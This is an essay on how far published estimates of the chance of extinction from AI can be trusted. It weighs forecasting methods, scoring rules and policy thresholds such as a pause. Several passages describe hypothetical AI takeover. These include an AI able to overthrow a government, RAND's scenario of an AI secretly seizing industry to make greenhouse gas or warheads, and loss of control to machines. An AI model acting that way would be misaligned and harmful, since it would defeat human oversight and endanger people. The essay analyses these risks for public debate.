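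Even thousands of past cases might not be enough for a reliable estimate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal takes a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern, and extends the pattern to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a chance of 3 in a billion over 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The pattern holds over three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers seven more. If the pattern curved down very slightly, the estimate could be 1,000 times smaller.

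A good theory can help estimate the probability of an event that has never been observed. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls as their energy rises. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is estimates of how much computing power a human brain uses, which bear on when machines might match people but not on whether people would then lose control.

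The remaining basis for these estimates is judgment. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by AI ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. They conclude that forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches more credible than other people's. That conclusion goes too far, because the tournament's experts gave much higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the AI advances that later happened. Some people's hunches about AI progress are evidently better than others', though that doesn't establish whose hunches about extinction are better.

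Narayanan and Kapoor's last premise is that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By this standard, a government that bans the open release of AI models owes an explanation to the people and companies who would have benefited, and citing an expert's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe doesn't provide one.

That is a good objection to relying on an unexplained probability, but a weaker one to the ban itself. A government could explain the ban by describing how a released model might help someone make a virus, and critics could examine that explanation without needing a probability. Doing nothing also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who is sceptical of doom forecasts, told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making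 the decisions.

### Can a track record expose an exaggerator?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy is not enough reason to trust a forecaster who has no model, because a track record can't reveal the error that matters most here, which is giving a 1% chance to events whose real chance is one in a million.

A thought experiment compares two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F is the better forecaster by construction, and the question is how many forecasts each must make before F has a 95% chance of getting the better average score.

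The number of forecasts F needs depends on the scoring rule. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it is on the order of a hundred million under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The penalty is 0.69 for 50%, 4.6 for 1%, and infinite for 0%.

The numbers are this large because F and G give different answers to only one question in a hundred. On those questions, G's Brier score is worse by about 0.00003 on average, so the average gap over all questions is about 0.0000003. Luck typically changes the score on a single question by far more, about 0.2. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out some constant factors, and including them raises the totals to about two billion and two trillion.

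However, they also assume that F and G forecast different sets of events. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions, so most of the luck cancels out because F and G give identical answers 99% of the time. Redoing the calculation with shared questions gives a much smaller number.

| What the two forecasters answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
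| The same questions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| The same questions, all with a true chance below 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Overestimation is even easier to detect in the case that worries Narayanan and Kapoor most. Suppose G gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, about three should happen, and the chance that none does would be under 5% (0.99^300). If none happens, that is decent evidence that G's floor is too high. Overestimates of rare events are hard to detect in an ordinary mixed record, but they are not "simply empirically undetectable".

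Their other objection to track records, that skill at forecasting one kind of event may not carry over to another, is better. If someone who is excellent at calling elections announced that aliens would land within a year, you wouldn't start to expect aliens. Similarly, a forecaster could do well on 300 questions about coups and meteorites and still be very bad at forecasting extinction from AI. This is the reference class problem again, and scoring more forecasts doesn't remove it.

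The thought experiment has little bearing on claims near 50%, because a forecaster who keeps saying 50% when the true chance is 25% will usually fall behind a perfect one within a few dozen shared questions. In November 2026 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Forecasters can't be tested on a few dozen AI takeovers, so the problem of carrying over skill from other questions applies to Christiano's 50% as much as to a 1%. But part of his view can be checked soon. Patel, the interviewer, summarised Christiano as seeing a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. If no such system exists by November 2027, that will count mildly against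 the forecast.

### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are inflated, partly because of who makes them. People who go into AI research tend to believe that AI can change the world, and in some circles a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. The forecasting community also overlaps heavily with effective altruism. The tournament results partly support this suspicion, since the experts had closer ties to effective altruism than the superforecasters and gave higher estimates.

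Selection can also lower the estimates, because people who expect AI to kill everyone have good reason not to build it, and those whose careers depend on AI have good reason to think it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a note that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set those reasons aside on the grounds that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but it isn't evidence of whether the estimates are too high or too low on average. On the questions with known answers, both groups in the tournament had underestimated AI progress.

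They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster infinitely for giving 0% to something that then happens, but very little for giving 1% to something that never happens. They infer that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should rationally report the high end.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Under the scoring rule, reporting one in a million when the truth is 1% brings an average penalty about eight times as large as the opposite mistake. The best report is still the mean of the two, about 0.5%, which is also the correct probability for someone with those beliefs. The Brier score, which has no infinite penalties, gives the same answer. Narayanan and Kapoor agree in another note that the mean is the correct probability, though they suggest that the median might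 be closer to what people intuitively mean by a "true belief". That is a reason to publish the whole range, but it doesn't show that the scoring rule inflates estimates.

titotal describes a more convincing source of inflation, which is misplaced humility. A man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes is asked for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Being 99% sure that it won't happen feels arrogant to him, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Anyone who treats "I don't know" as a reason to stay above a few per cent will overestimate nearly every rare event. titotal lists biases in the other direction too, such as assuming that the future will resemble the present, and doesn't claim to know which ones win.

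### The case for numbers

Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to the 2024 essay that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that words like "negligible" make those claims unclear. Numbers also show how much new evidence would change people's minds. In Hickman's example, one person puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would worry more after an AI-enabled cyberattack that cut off America's electricity for a day. The first person, who thinks such an attack has a 1% chance of happening, would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who thinks it has an 80% chance, would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

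The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of extinction, gives an overall extinction risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times their original total. This supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught the mistake if the person had said "very unlikely, but I'd be more worried after a big attack".

Hickman also values forecasts for how they change over time. In December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. Their estimate rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still writing that there would be no war. Aggregated judgment succeeded here on a question with few close precedents. But the forecasters could watch troops arriving at the border, and they learned the answer within three months.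 Forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 can't be corrected this way, so Hickman's argument works best for forecasts of its precursors. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They welcome forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

People who refuse to give a probability of catastrophe can still rely on one implicitly. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called a p(doom) of 15% optimistic, Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than a figure they would be comfortable calling optimistic, which puts their own threshold at around 0.015%. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a comparison between two probabilities. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard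 to estimate, and thought that policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* builds its case on this symmetry. It argues that urgent research and precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that within a decade humanity develops technology it can't be confident of surviving. The premise is modest and requires little of forecasters. It also describes a less severe event than extinction, because humanity might lack confidence that it will survive a technology and still be likely to survive it. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving such a technology, a 1% chance of developing it would imply a 0.1% chance of extinction. That could still justify a lot of research, but it would take more to justify a ban.

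*the basic argument for ai safety* quotes a critic who rejects even the 1% figure because superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the chance of it arriving in this one is very small. That would be reasonable if the decades were alike, but companies are spending enormous sums to build superintelligence in this one, and progress has sped up, at least at Anthropic.

### Arguments before numbers

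The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes the debate as a stack of layers in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, published in October. The bottom layer holds the arguments that occur to everyone, the next holds the standard rejoinders, and the one above holds the replies to those rejoinders. Gowers's own first argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill people. He came to see this as a bottom-layer argument, the kind that makes people who have studied the subject roll their eyes. He asks anyone who dismisses the risk to at least learn the rejoinders to their reasons and find answers to them. He does not recommend a probability to readers because he is too uncertain himself.

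This suits a reader who wants to know what the disagreement is about, and it would have improved most of the reports that give a figure without analysis. But Gowers soon uses a number himself to explain why mathematicians should work on AI safety. He says that cutting the risk by 0.1% would save more than eight million expected lives. If he means 0.1 percentage points, that is true whether the risk falls from 30% to 29.9% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, so people who disagree about p(doom) can accept his argument if they think that the risk is at least 0.1% and that mathematicians can reduce it by that much.

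Some sceptics criticise individual estimates rather than all of them at once. In his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad goes through published claims about climate, AI and biological catastrophe and looks for the argument behind each. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* does the same with a 2025 RAND Corporation study of how AI might cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads to kill everyone, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough potent greenhouse gas to do so. The article asks why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't also build more warheads.

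That is a fair criticism of the consistency of the two conclusions, but if the AI could build the warheads, RAND's analysis gains another route to extinction. Breakthrough Journal also relies on the lack of clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models, while Hubinger's warning was about future models. Even so, breaking an estimate into its parts produces a specific claim that the next researcher can check, which arguing over 3% or 10% rarely does.

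### What people use the forecasts for

The economist and columnist Tim Harford asks what a p(doom) is for. People make predictions as small talk, to get attention, and to build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, had a method that didn't work especially well, so he heavily advertised the forecasts that came true. People sometimes also want help with a decision, but even then an accurate number may not be enough. Planners at a maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They might have got the total exactly right, but they hadn't considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

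The same could happen with AI. A government that somehow knew the risk was 10% still wouldn't know whether to guard against stolen models, engineered viruses or a slow loss of control to machines. Harford doubts that swapping p(doom) figures is a good way to begin that conversation, and worries that it draws attention away from nuclear war and pandemics. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment doesn't settle whether it does, because it concerned AI's current harms.

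Véliz thinks the forecasts do damage. She told The Irish Times that people who panic may freeze, or may hand power to those who don't deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety. She wants the public to be wary of technology companies that sell risk management while adding to the risk. Her advice would apply to a law that only the largest AI companies could afford to obey. Yet a forecast that benefits its author can still be correct. Véliz says the spread of predictions shows that "we are clueless", but she thinks the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth than the high ones.

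### Policies that survive a wrong number

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the AI risk is negligible. Their follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, gives pandemic preparedness as an example. A 2019 report by a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries.

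The break-even formula from earlier shows that the case for pandemic preparation depends little on AI. Preparing the whole world would cost about $12 billion a year. A pandemic that cost 5% of the world economy would cause a loss of roughly $4 trillion. If preparation halved that loss, it would pay for itself once the chance of such a pandemic passed 12 / (4,000 × 0.5), or 0.6% a year, even without counting deaths. Ministers could therefore support the spending whether they think AI will never help anyone make a virus or will double the danger.

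Governments mostly didn't spend the money on pandemic preparedness. At least 11 panels and commissions have recommended improvements since the 2009 flu pandemic, and countries never carried out most of them. The follow-up essay blames voters for rewarding relief but not prevention. Those warnings came with well-supported numbers, so a lack of good estimates may not be what keeps governments from acting on AI risk. The essay makes a similar argument about cybersecurity, where Lloyd's of London already declines to insure against severe state-backed attacks.

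*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay from the same newsletter, calls for resilience against catastrophes and for treating reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan made this the programme of a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They favour a broad portfolio of defences, of which aligning AI models is only one, and want resilience, now the most neglected part, to become central. They also want to reform institutions. For instance, if slow clinical trials stop AI from curing diseases, they would look for ways to test drugs faster.

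The programme includes measuring how close AI is to automating AI research. In Kapoor and colleagues' first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. METR found faster progress at Anthropic on well-defined tasks, so both results can be true. Kapoor and colleagues think the gap between the two kinds of task is growing. Repeating the tests takes few resources and is worthwhile for almost any p(doom), because the results could change the views of both optimists and pessimists.

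These resilience policies are less robust at the top of the range. Monitoring for new viruses and securing hospital computers would help against criminals with AI tools, but would do little to stop the kind of system Christiano describes, which could overthrow a government. Kapoor and colleagues expect human institutions to slow down even very capable AI, which would give these policies time to work. But if Christiano is right, a government that did everything on their list would still face most of the danger.

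### A pause, and the number it needs

A commenter on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests first finding the values of p(doom) at which a decision would change. If you would make the same decision at 10% and at 90%, there is no point in arguing about which estimate is right.

To inform a government's decision about whether to act, a probability must also estimate the risk if the government does not act. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader of Hanania points out that some low forecasts may assume governments will intervene, which would make it circular to use them as an argument against intervention. Unlike the baseline for asteroids, which can leave out human action, the baseline for AI is unclear because companies make their systems controllable partly in order to sell them.

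Christiano wants companies to pause the algorithmic progress behind frontier AI until security and alignment catch up. Suppose a one-year pause would cause 10 million deaths by delaying medical advances, and would cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth (both figures are invented). With eight billion people alive, the pause would be expected to save more lives than it loses if the chance of extinction without it is above 10 million / (8 billion × 0.1), or 1.25%. The table applies this calculation to some published figures. It treats each as the chance of extinction without a pause, although the people who gave them defined the event and the deadline differently.

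| Chance without a pause | Who gave a figure like this | Expected lives saved by the pause | Worth losing 10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Christiano | 400 million | Yes |
| 3% | Tournament's AI experts | 24 million | Yes |
| 0.38% | Tournament's superforecasters | 3 million | No |

Another of Hanania's readers thinks that 2% and 17% call for much the same response, and here they do, since both are above the threshold. But 3% is above the threshold and 0.38% is below it, so the response depends on which estimate is used. Those two estimates come from groups who argued for months without persuading each other.

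The threshold also depends on how much of the risk the pause removes. If it removed only a hundredth, the threshold would be 12.5%, so a pause would be justified at Christiano's 50% but not at Hinton's "not unreasonable" 10%. If restrictions make the danger worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, no probability of catastrophe would justify them.

If the calculation also counts a million billion future lives that extinction would prevent, the original pause passes at any probability above one in ten million. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell is reason enough to believe in God. With a loss that large, all three figures in the table lead to the same conclusion, as would nearly any number a forecaster made up.
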